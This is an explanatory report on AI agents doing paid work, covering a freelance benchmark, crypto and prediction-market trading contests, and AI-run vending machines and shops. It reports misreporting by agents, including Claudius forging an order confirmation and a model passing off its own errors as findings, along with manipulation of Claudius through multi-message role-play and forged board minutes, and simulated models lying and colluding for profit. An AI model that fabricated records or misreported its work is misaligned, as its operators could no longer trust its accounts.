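| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The most recent score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which also lists GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Scale Labs had ranked Opus 5.5 first before Fable 5.2 appeared.

Better models account for only part of the rise. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July tests also used stronger scaffolding. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, if it needed one, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from $30 in the original tests. But the model clearly mattered too, since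 Fable 5 passed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5 in the same round of tests.

The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that an agent could take over 41.3% of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical work, anything that requires talking to the client, and jobs whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The briefs were unusually complete because they came from freelancers who had already finished the job. A real client may leave out something important and explain it only when asked.

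In February 2026, when scores were still very low, Brand and Burnham made a similar objection to the RLI and two other benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expected progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do whole jobs. That still seems right. An agent that passes RLI projects can do a good deal of paid work, provided someone else finds the work and deals with the client.

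### Why most of a job can be worth nothing

A client normally pays for a usable result. A video that stops halfway or a logo in a file that won't open may represent most of the work and still be worthless to the person who ordered it. When Scale Labs analysed failed RLI projects, 45.6% had poor-quality work, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, for example with a house that changed shape between views. (A project can fail in more than one way.)

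Simple arithmetic shows how quickly small faults add up. Suppose a job has 20 requirements, and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one. On average it meets 19 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that it meets all 20 is:

*0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36*

With a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, it would finish only 12% of such jobs perfectly, and with a 98% chance it would finish 67%. Real errors tend to cluster, and clients forgive some faults, so the true numbers will differ. But the calculation suggests how a moderate improvement in reliability could produce the kind of jump the RLI recorded in 2026.

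The research group Epoch AI has tested this gap on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on what its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They stressed that this was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

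Some of the mistakes were serious. In a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and someone who read only the written conclusions might have believed it. The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples.

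Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On the task of analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, whose role is closer to a freelancer's.

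Fable 5.2 met Epoch's standard on none of Epoch's tasks but passed about two-fifths of the RLI's projects. These results are compatible because Epoch's tasks require more context about the organisation, and Epoch demanded everything it would expect of its own staff. RLI judges assess whether the work is as good as one freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

### Can an agent tell when it has finished?

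A freelancer who sends in bad work may lose the fee and get a poor review, so an agent needs to be able to assess whether its work is good enough. Agents seem to be weak at this. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older agents matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

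The judge accepted about 43 projects, and people accepted 15. If GPT-5.5 had used this judge to decide what to send to clients, at least 28 of the 43 clients would have received work they had good reason to refuse.

One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, which agents are still bad at. A busy client might also miss the problem and pay, but would probably find out when a builder tried to use the 3D model, so this would be a poor basis for a business.

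### What the work costs the agent

An agent that pays for its own computing has to cover its failures as well as its successes. Qu and colleagues therefore count failed attempts among the costs that its expected revenue must cover. For freelance jobs paid only on acceptance, a simple version of the sum is:

*expected profit per job = (chance of acceptance × price) − cost of the attempt*

The RLI's total value of $143,991 averages about $600 per project. At Fable 5's acceptance rate of 15.8%, an average attempt would earn about $95. The agent could spend up to $150 per project, and would have lost about $55 on average if it had always spent that much. The Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough that most projects would finish below it, so the real result could have been a profit or a loss.

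Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% raises the expected income to about $248 per attempt. For a project at the median price of $200, the expected income is $83. These estimates assume that the agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. That is uncertain, though the July tests found that success did not fall as the work took people longer. The estimates also leave out the site's commission, the time spent on unsuccessful bids, and the cost of any human review.

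The RLI has its own measure of cost, "autoflation", which answers a different question. It is the percentage by which the total price of all the projects would fall if the cheapest worker able to complete each one did it, whether a person or an AI:

*autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs ÷ sum of the human costs)*

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and an agent can complete only the $200 one, for $20. The total falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%. This excludes whatever the agent spent failing at the other two. The measure is reasonable for a buyer who already knows which jobs an agent can do, but an agent looking for work would have to pay to find out.

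The jobs that agents do reliably may not stay well paid. Early successes on the RLI included sound effects, logos, advertising images and reports, which clients can often get directly from the same models. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step itself, without hiring someone else's agent.

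## Trading with a funded account

Trading is one of the easiest ways to put an AI agent to work with real money. A shop or a freelancer earns nothing until a customer decides to buy, whereas a trader only needs someone to take the other side of an order. On a busy exchange there is nearly always someone willing to do that, and they don't care whether an AI placed the order. Making a profit is much harder, because every trade incurs a fee and many of the people on the other side are professionals.

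To trade, an agent needs a funded account, market data it can read, and permission to place orders. Its developer will usually also want limits on losses, such as a maximum bet, a cap on borrowing, or a standing order that closes a losing position at a set price. The agent doesn't need permission to withdraw money, so its developer can block it from sending funds elsewhere.

### Alpha Arena's first season

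The best-known test is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Its first season lasted from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, and did not intervene in their decisions.

The models traded perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price that never expire. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short one gains when it falls. Traders can use leverage, meaning they put down only part of the position's value. Alpha Arena capped leverage at 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). At that level, $1,000 controls a $20,000 position, and a 5% move against it wipes out the $1,000.

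Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how the trading worked. Every two to three minutes, a program sent each model the same instructions, along with recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six coins, and the state of the model's account. The models had no news, no web search and no record of their earlier decisions except the plans attached to open positions. They could open a long or short position, hold it or close it. For each new position, a model chose the size, the leverage and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss.

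Nof1 revised the prompt extensively before the contest. An early version listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them backwards despite a note explaining the order. In trial runs, the models also traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 required exit plans, encouraged fewer and larger positions, and introduced leverage. The trading styles seen in the contest were therefore partly a result of Nof1's changes.

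One of Claude's trades shows how leverage magnifies gains. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude took a long position on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, worth about $67,000. It held the position through 443 checks over almost 16 hours, until bitcoin reached the target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically. The 2.75% rise in bitcoin earned Claude about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account, but it still finished the season with a heavy loss.

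| Model | Final balance, from the returns in Sina | Final balance in ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,470 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,734 | $4,126 |

The second set of figures comes from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025), which adds that the contest's website showed worse results. Coinlive's *China’s AI Bot Crushes American Built ChatGPT in Crypto Trading Contest* cites CoinGlass data in which Qwen gained only 7.5% and every other model lost money. The sources may disagree partly because they took their readings at different times, since leveraged accounts can change a lot within hours. On either set of figures in the table, the six accounts together lost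 between 28% and 30% of their $60,000.

According to Sina, Qwen made 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and kept losing money to fees as it changed its positions. The exchange charges a percentage of the whole position, including the leveraged part, so a few large trades can also incur high fees. Nof1 found that Qwen consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of Gemini's.

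The balances also leave out the cost of compute. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test in which running 416 trading scenarios cost $8.25 with a newer Qwen model and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents per scenario. A model that decides every three minutes for 17 days makes 8,160 decisions, which would cost about $160 or $4,000 at those rates. The higher figure is well above Qwen's profit of $2,232 and equals 40% of its $10,000 starting balance. These estimates are only a rough guide because Alpha Arena used different models and prompts.

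### Season 1.5 and the wait for season 2

Nof1 ran a second contest, season 1.5, from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks in four parallel versions of the contest, with $10,000 per model in each, or $320,000 in total. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes the four versions: one gave the models news and a memory, another stressed protecting capital, a third let the models see their rivals' results, and the last required high leverage on every trade.

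Together, the accounts lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best. Sina reports that it returned 34.59% in the contest where it could see its rivals and 12.11% across all four contests, while Aigazine reports a final balance of $14,673, which would be a gain of nearly 47%. Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen, which had won the first season by trading rarely, made 1,418 trades under the same prompt.

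As of late November 2026, season 2 had not begun. Nof1 plans to include a model of its own, allow web searches and run the contest for longer. The company raised $15 million in May 2026, so the publicity has probably been worth far more to it than any trading profit, as with XBOW's leaderboard ranking. Azhang told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated scaffolding and data to have a chance.

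### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies that traders give the event about a 60% chance, so an agent profits only by correctly spotting where other traders are wrong. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes. They could not borrow, move money out, or put more than 15% of their account into one market.

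| Model | Trades | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | $8,398 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | $7,999 |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | $7,950 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | $7,409 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | $6,950 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | $6,925 |

All six models lost money, even though they had no leverage. Grok 4.1 Fast traded least and lost most, so overtrading can't be the whole explanation. In the first 34 days, it won only 15.4% of its bets that ran to a result. Doing more research did not help the models.

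From 9 February, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket, a larger market where they could search for their own bets. They lost only 1.1% on average in four weeks. One made no trades, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the others chose better bets or found fairer prices.

### Thousands of agents trading memecoins

The largest test by number of accounts was DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the same Qwen model traded 12 memecoins for all of them. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) explains that users could adjust settings and write strategies, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades.

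Barton and colleagues report that the median account ended with 49% of its starting value and that 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Yet users withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, so some accounts, perhaps the larger ones, must have done much better than the median.

Fees alone could have caused a loss of that size. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so buying a token and selling it again at the same price left 0.977 × 0.977, or about 95.5%, of the money. An agent that did this 15 times with its whole account would have:

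*0.955¹⁵ ≈ 0.50*

That amounts to losing half the money without making a bad prediction. The contest was also harsher than an ordinary market because its rules periodically eliminated the weakest token.

### How much of a 22% gain could be luck?

Suppose that six traders have no skill. Their daily returns average zero and have a standard deviation of 5%, the usual measure of how widely they vary. Each day is independent of the last, and each trader is independent of the others. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so for a 17-day contest it is:

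*5% × √17 ≈ 21%*

If the returns follow a bell curve, the best of six unskilled traders will on average finish 1.27 standard deviations above zero, a gain of about 26%. Qwen won the first season with a gain of 22.3%. Under these assumptions, at least one of six unskilled traders would match or beat Qwen's return in about 59% of contests.

The assumptions are rough. A daily volatility of 5% may well be too low, since DeepSeek's account fell from more than $20,000 around 27 October to $10,489 about a week later. At 8%, the expected best result is a gain of 42%. But the six models traded the same coins and most began losing around the same time, which narrows the gap between the best and the average. If any two traders' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best result at 5% volatility shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.5), from a gain of 26% to about 18%, and fees reduce it further. Qwen's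 result would then be somewhat better than expected, but still far from good evidence of skill.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating random trades in the same coins, with similar leverage and frequency. In late October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, random trading matched the best model in about 10% of runs. At that rate, the chance that at least one of six random traders would do as well is about 47%. By the end of the season, none of the models looked better than random.

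A lucky result was more likely in Season 1.5, which had more accounts. With 32 independent accounts, 14 days and the same 5% daily volatility, the best account would be expected to gain about 39% by chance, more than the 34.59% that Sina reports for Grok. (The accounts were not fully independent, since each model had four of them.) Small accidents also affected results in a later, mostly simulated group of agents. When Barton and colleagues compared two versions of one agent that differed only by a 15-minute shift in schedule, one lost $88 and the other gained $21.

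The evidence that these agents usually lose money is stronger than the evidence that any of them can make it, because it comes from many accounts in several markets. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. An accurate news story about a contest's winner could therefore give the wrong impression of how the agents usually perform.

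Detecting a skilled trader would take much longer than 17 days. Suppose an agent really does gain 0.5% a day on average, enough to multiply its money about sixfold in a year. With daily variation of 5%, it would need 400 days for its expected gain to reach two standard deviations, a common minimum for taking a result seriously:

*(2 × 5% ÷ 0.5%)² = 400*

Replaying past prices to get a longer record can badly mislead with language models, because a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 was trained on text about what happened that month. Simulated orders also fill too easily. Zhang and colleagues found that real orders often failed because nobody would trade at the agent's price, while their simulated orders always went through.

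### How far the gains could grow

A trading agent with a real edge could double its income by starting with twice the money, while a freelance agent would have to find and finish twice as much work. A 22.3% gain is $2,230 on $10,000 and $223,000 on $1 million, at about the same compute cost, and losses grow in the same proportion.

This works until the agent's own orders start to move prices. The major coins are traded so heavily that this limit is far away. *Fundamentals of Perpetual Futures* (2022) puts total trading at more than $100 billion a day. It also cites an estimate that over 70% of crypto trading volume is fake, but Claude's $67,000 position would have been tiny even compared with the rest. Prediction markets are much smaller. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* finds that the median market on risks such as wars and bank failures has had $82,000 of trading in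 total. An agent with $1 million that put 15% of its money into a market of that size would be trying to trade $150,000, almost twice that total. Memecoins can be just as hard to sell in quantity, as SCOOP showed.

When many small accounts make the same trade, they can move the price as one large trader would. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents on DX Terminal Pro bought a token called FEET within one hour, and together they pushed up the price they paid. During Alpha Arena, outsiders could copy the models' trades as they happened, according to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions*. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, wondered how a strategy could keep working if everyone shared it.

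People who find a profitable agent have a good reason to keep quiet. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but expects that when such strategies start working, the public won't hear about it for a while. Public contests also give agents poorer data and slower access to markets than a hedge fund would. Contest results are good evidence of what a general-purpose model does with $10,000 and a simple prompt, but much weaker evidence of what private firms can do with the same model.

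## An office shop run by Claude

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a shop for employees in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. Claude lost money at first. By December the shop had few loss-making weeks, but people had built much more support around the model. Determined reporters in a newsroom could still talk Claude into giving everything away.

### Andon Labs and the first shop

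The start-up Andon Labs, founded by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, built the shop. The company began by testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic was among its early customers. One such ability is gathering resources over a long period, which Andon measured with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. Andon then suggested to Anthropic that they try a real one. The first version took about three days to build because it reused most of the simulation's code, according to Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the founders.

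Backlund said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* that one practical reason for choosing vending machines was that even a badly run machine gets customers, because people walk past it, while a new online shop may get none. Andon could afford a shop that lost money because its income comes from AI companies that want to know how their models behave in such settings.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an office shop made up of a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. Claudius received a starting balance, instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below $0.

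Claudius could search the web, change the prices on the iPad and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. A month of messages was too much text for the model to read at once, so it kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow. Its email tool could not send real email. Messages it addressed to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which supplied the goods and sent people to restock the fridge.

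Claudius decided what to stock and what to charge, but it did not hold the shop's money, and people carried out the transactions. Customers paid by card or through the payment app Venmo, and the "bank account" that Claudius could see was an entry in Andon's own database. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon's staff let most purchases through but checked the big ones, and would have refused a $6,000 cube of titanium, for example.

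### How the shop lost money

One employee asked, half as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Soon many others wanted one. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that these sales cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day in April.

Discounts also hurt the shop, but more slowly. Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, which other customers then used to get their own prices reduced. According to Lewis-Kraus, some employees made codes up, and one got 100% off. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When someone pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if nearly every customer was one, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

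A 25% discount takes much more than a quarter of a shop's profit. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. The profit is $1, but at 25% off the customer pays $2.25 and the profit is 25 cents. If *m* is the margin, meaning the share of the normal price left after paying for the goods, and *d* is the discount, the share of the profit that survives is:

*(m − d)/m*

Here the margin is a third, so a quarter of the profit survives. Anything with a margin below 25% sells at a loss.

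Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, increasing a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. For a while, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.

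The agent also budgeted badly. Petersson recalled that it once tried to buy five items at about $500 each. The order failed because the balance was only about $1,600, so it bought three, leaving roughly $100.

The best-known incident began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with someone at Andon Labs called Sarah, who did not exist. After an Andon employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver their orders. It returned to normal after writing notes about an imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

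Claudius sometimes told customers that an order was on its way when it had not yet contacted a supplier. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that in one such case, Andon's staff asked to see the order confirmation, and Claudius wrote a fake one, emailed it to itself and forwarded it to them. An owner relying on such records could not know what the shop had bought or what it owed.

### New tools and a manager

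Anthropic and Andon kept changing the shop for the rest of the year. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report published that December, describes the results. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither specially trained to run a shop. Its inventory list always showed what the shop had paid for each item. It had software to track customers, suppliers and orders, and a web browser to compare suppliers' prices and delivery times. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so every purchase had to go through a person.

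The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", also grew, adding a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in Anthropic's New York and London offices. Another agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Even some tungsten cubes became profitable, partly because Andon bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

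Anthropic and Andon also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it on Slack. In one message, Cash demanded a margin of at least 50% on everything and said it had to approve all financial decisions. It also wrote that the shop was $12,287.25 short of its $15,000 revenue target for the quarter, but the gap was $12,350.80 based on the revenue figure in the same message.

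After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund gives up the whole price, so it costs as much as four 25% discounts on the same item. Suppose that before the change the shop gave 100 such discounts and 10 refunds a month, all on $4 items:

*before: 100 × $1 + 10 × $4 = $140*

*after: 20 × $1 + 30 × $4 = $140*

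In this example the manager saves the shop nothing. It would save money only if the shop had started with more than ten discounts for every refund. Some refunds are owed to customers whose orders went wrong, so generosity may not explain the whole rise. But Cash was plainly lenient. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

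### Why procedures helped more

Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. When customers asked for a new product, Claudius used to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and customers had to wait longer, but the quotes became realistic.

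The likely reason is that a language model bases its reply on the text it has just read, and a generous offer is a natural reply to a friendly request for a bargain. Looking up the supplier's price gives the model a relevant fact before it makes the offer. Cash usually had no such fact to add. The founders told Latent Space that Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Cash would agree to make an exception, and after more discussion the two would hold the same view.

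Claudius and Cash sometimes talked all night, and their messages drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence". Petersson suspects that after a few hours they were reading mostly each other's messages and fell back into being agreeable assistants. Clothius was more useful than Cash. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

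This ranking is a judgement, since the new models, tools and instructions were introduced over the same months and nobody tested them separately. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the losses even if the agent had not improved.

Procedures also help only with problems that someone has foreseen. An engineer asked the shop to fix a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. Cash looked up what wholesalers charged and proposed 65 cents a pound for 400 pounds, with the shop and the customer settling any difference later. Both agents were ready to go ahead without checking whether the deal was legal, until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

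### What the profit figures leave out

Anthropic's chart of profits over time, which combines all the locations, has few loss-making weeks in the later months. These are not full net profits, however, as Anthropic does not mention the cost of running the models, including the several agents on Slack and the all-night conversations.

The December report also mentions no wages for the Anthropic employees who helped keep the New York and London fridges stocked, although Claudius's original instructions said that Andon charged by the hour for physical work. The shop used office space that Anthropic provided, and Andon's engineers rebuilt its software several times.

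Cash reported $2,649.20 in revenue so far that quarter, which gives a rough idea of how much these costs matter. Even if every item had earned the 50% margin that Cash demanded, the shop would have kept about $1,325 after paying for the goods. At $20 an hour, that would pay for 66 hours of human help, with nothing left for compute.

The customers were also unusual. Few offices would buy so many tungsten cubes or stress balls with an AI company's logo, or spend months trying to trick the shopkeeper. The founders disagreed about whether the simulation or the office shops were the more realistic test. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that if nobody knew an AI was running a machine, the simulation would predict its results better than the shops at AI companies do. Backlund thought people would try to mess with any agent they could chat with.

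### The Wall Street Journal's reporters

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic and Andon installed a vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, the columnist who hosted it, wrote the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished. Claudius, the AI agent running the machine, started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The machine had no locks or sensors, and Stern unpacked and shelved the goods.

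The first version used the old model, Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a one-day free-for-all. Her colleague Rob Barry then told Claudius that it had broken a company rule about revealing people's identities, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so Claudius set every price to zero.

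Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a live fish, several bottles of wine and, for "marketing purposes", a PlayStation 5, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, which may be why Slashdot's headline puts the loss at only hundreds of dollars. If the $80 limit was in force, a person presumably had to approve the PlayStation, which costs far more than that.

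After a week Anthropic and Andon switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. For a while the new version refused price cuts and special orders. Long then returned with two forged documents: a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun for the newspaper's staff, and board minutes that suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, which eventually accepted the news, and everything was free again. The trial ended after three weeks with the business bankrupt.

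The second version was somewhat harder to fool, since fooling it took forged paperwork. Long's success with the first version fits a pattern that Backlund had described months earlier to The Cognitive Revolution. Claudius usually resisted a trick that took one or two messages but gave in whenever someone built up a story over ten or more. Anthropic and Andon suggested to Stern a related cause, that the model can lose track of its goals and limits as instructions and conversations pile up in the text it has to read.

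A human shop assistant who received strange orders from a board would probably phone the owner, but Claudius could only ask Cash, which had no more information than Claudius did. Anthropic's Logan Graham told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse, and that the model in the trial had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

Most people would not forge board minutes to get free chips, but in a shop open to the public, one customer who does can make the goods free for everyone. When Claudius dropped its prices to zero, the change applied to all customers.

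### Does helpfulness make a poor trader?

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training models to be helpful. Developers reward a model for responses that users find useful, and a customer who asks for a discount wants to get it. Anthropic says Claudius made business decisions like a friend who just wants to be nice. Petersson told Latent Space that he and Backlund had wanted an entrepreneur that might stock an item once five other people had asked for it. Instead, Claudius treated each request as a task.

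This explains the discounts and free items well. It also fits Cash's record of approving about eight of every nine requests despite instructions to put profit first. But helpfulness doesn't explain the missed Irn-Bru sale, which would have pleased the customer and made $85. Nobody benefited from the imaginary Venmo account either, or from spending nearly the whole balance on three items. Those look more like failures of planning and memory. The forged minutes exposed another weakness, because an agent that cared only about following its board's orders would also have given everything away.

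Andon installed a similar machine at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and its founders had the impression that Grok was harder to manipulate than Claude, though Grok is an assistant too. Later Claude models went to the other extreme in Andon's simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. A TechCrunch story, shared by LampLighter (2026) in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*, reported that Opus 5 made record profits by lying and colluding. Training a model as an assistant evidently doesn't have to make it easy to take advantage of. In the office shop, better instructions curbed many of the unwise discounts.

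### Results since December 2025

By June 2026, most of the leading AI companies had a machine like this, according to Latent Space. At Anthropic, Claudius and Cash now ran on a newer Sonnet model and divided the work more sensibly. Claudius handled daily requests and was less likely to quote too low a price, while Cash took on new projects such as a "mystery box". They could now buy from Amazon themselves, which led to a new kind of mistake. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed the order before reading the message.

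That month, Petersson said the office machine had been doing so well that it became a bit boring, and that he doubted people could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no sales or profit figures, and Andon has an interest in the project's success. By then the company had moved on to a street shop and a café.

Andon also let about 25 *Fortune* journalists order supplies for a conference through a newer agent, Vendo. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a fake letter on hotel stationery that presented one request as officially approved. The letter was a much simpler forgery than Long's, so its rejection is weak evidence that agents have become hard to fool. Vendo struggled more with ordinary orders. With dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered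 everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived only just in time. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things in parallel.

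## A street shop and a café with employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs, the start-up behind the office shops, put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both businesses had to pay rent and wages, and they needed walk-in customers. Both were still losing money five months later.

### Luna opens a shop

Andon Market opened on 10 April on Union Street, in an expensive part of San Francisco. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, Andon's founders, Petersson and Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit.

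Luna chose the branding and the stock, and found contractors and painters. Andon's staff did the shop work at first. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) reports that Luna then advertised for employees on Indeed and other job sites and invited 20 candidates to phone interviews. Petersson said Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes, yet turned down people with very good résumés. The founders had expected it to favour candidates who understood AI, but it rejected some of them because they had no retail experience, which seems reasonable for a shop job. Luna told candidates it was an AI if they asked, but didn't always mention it before they did.

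The stock included books, games, granola bars, honey and too many candles. A mug cost $28 and a bar of soap $10. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Later in April, its staff scheduling mistakes forced the shop to close for three days.

Luna was harder to bargain with than Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, a customer describes failing to get a discount on a $75 hoodie or to make Luna reveal its margins. He was, however, less persistent than the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters.

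### What people did for Luna

Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, Fortune reports. The company's staff also obtained the permits and dealt with problems such as what to pay workers whose shifts Luna had cancelled, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from 23 April.

Luna made most of the everyday decisions. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna listed tinned seafood, greeting cards and art deals among the things it had approved without asking anyone. It told Sherwood News, in *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, that it needed Andon's consent to make large purchases or change the opening hours. It also said that an Andon employee had told it to stop deferring so many decisions, and had questioned why it kept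 reordering bottled water when the shop could offer free tap water.

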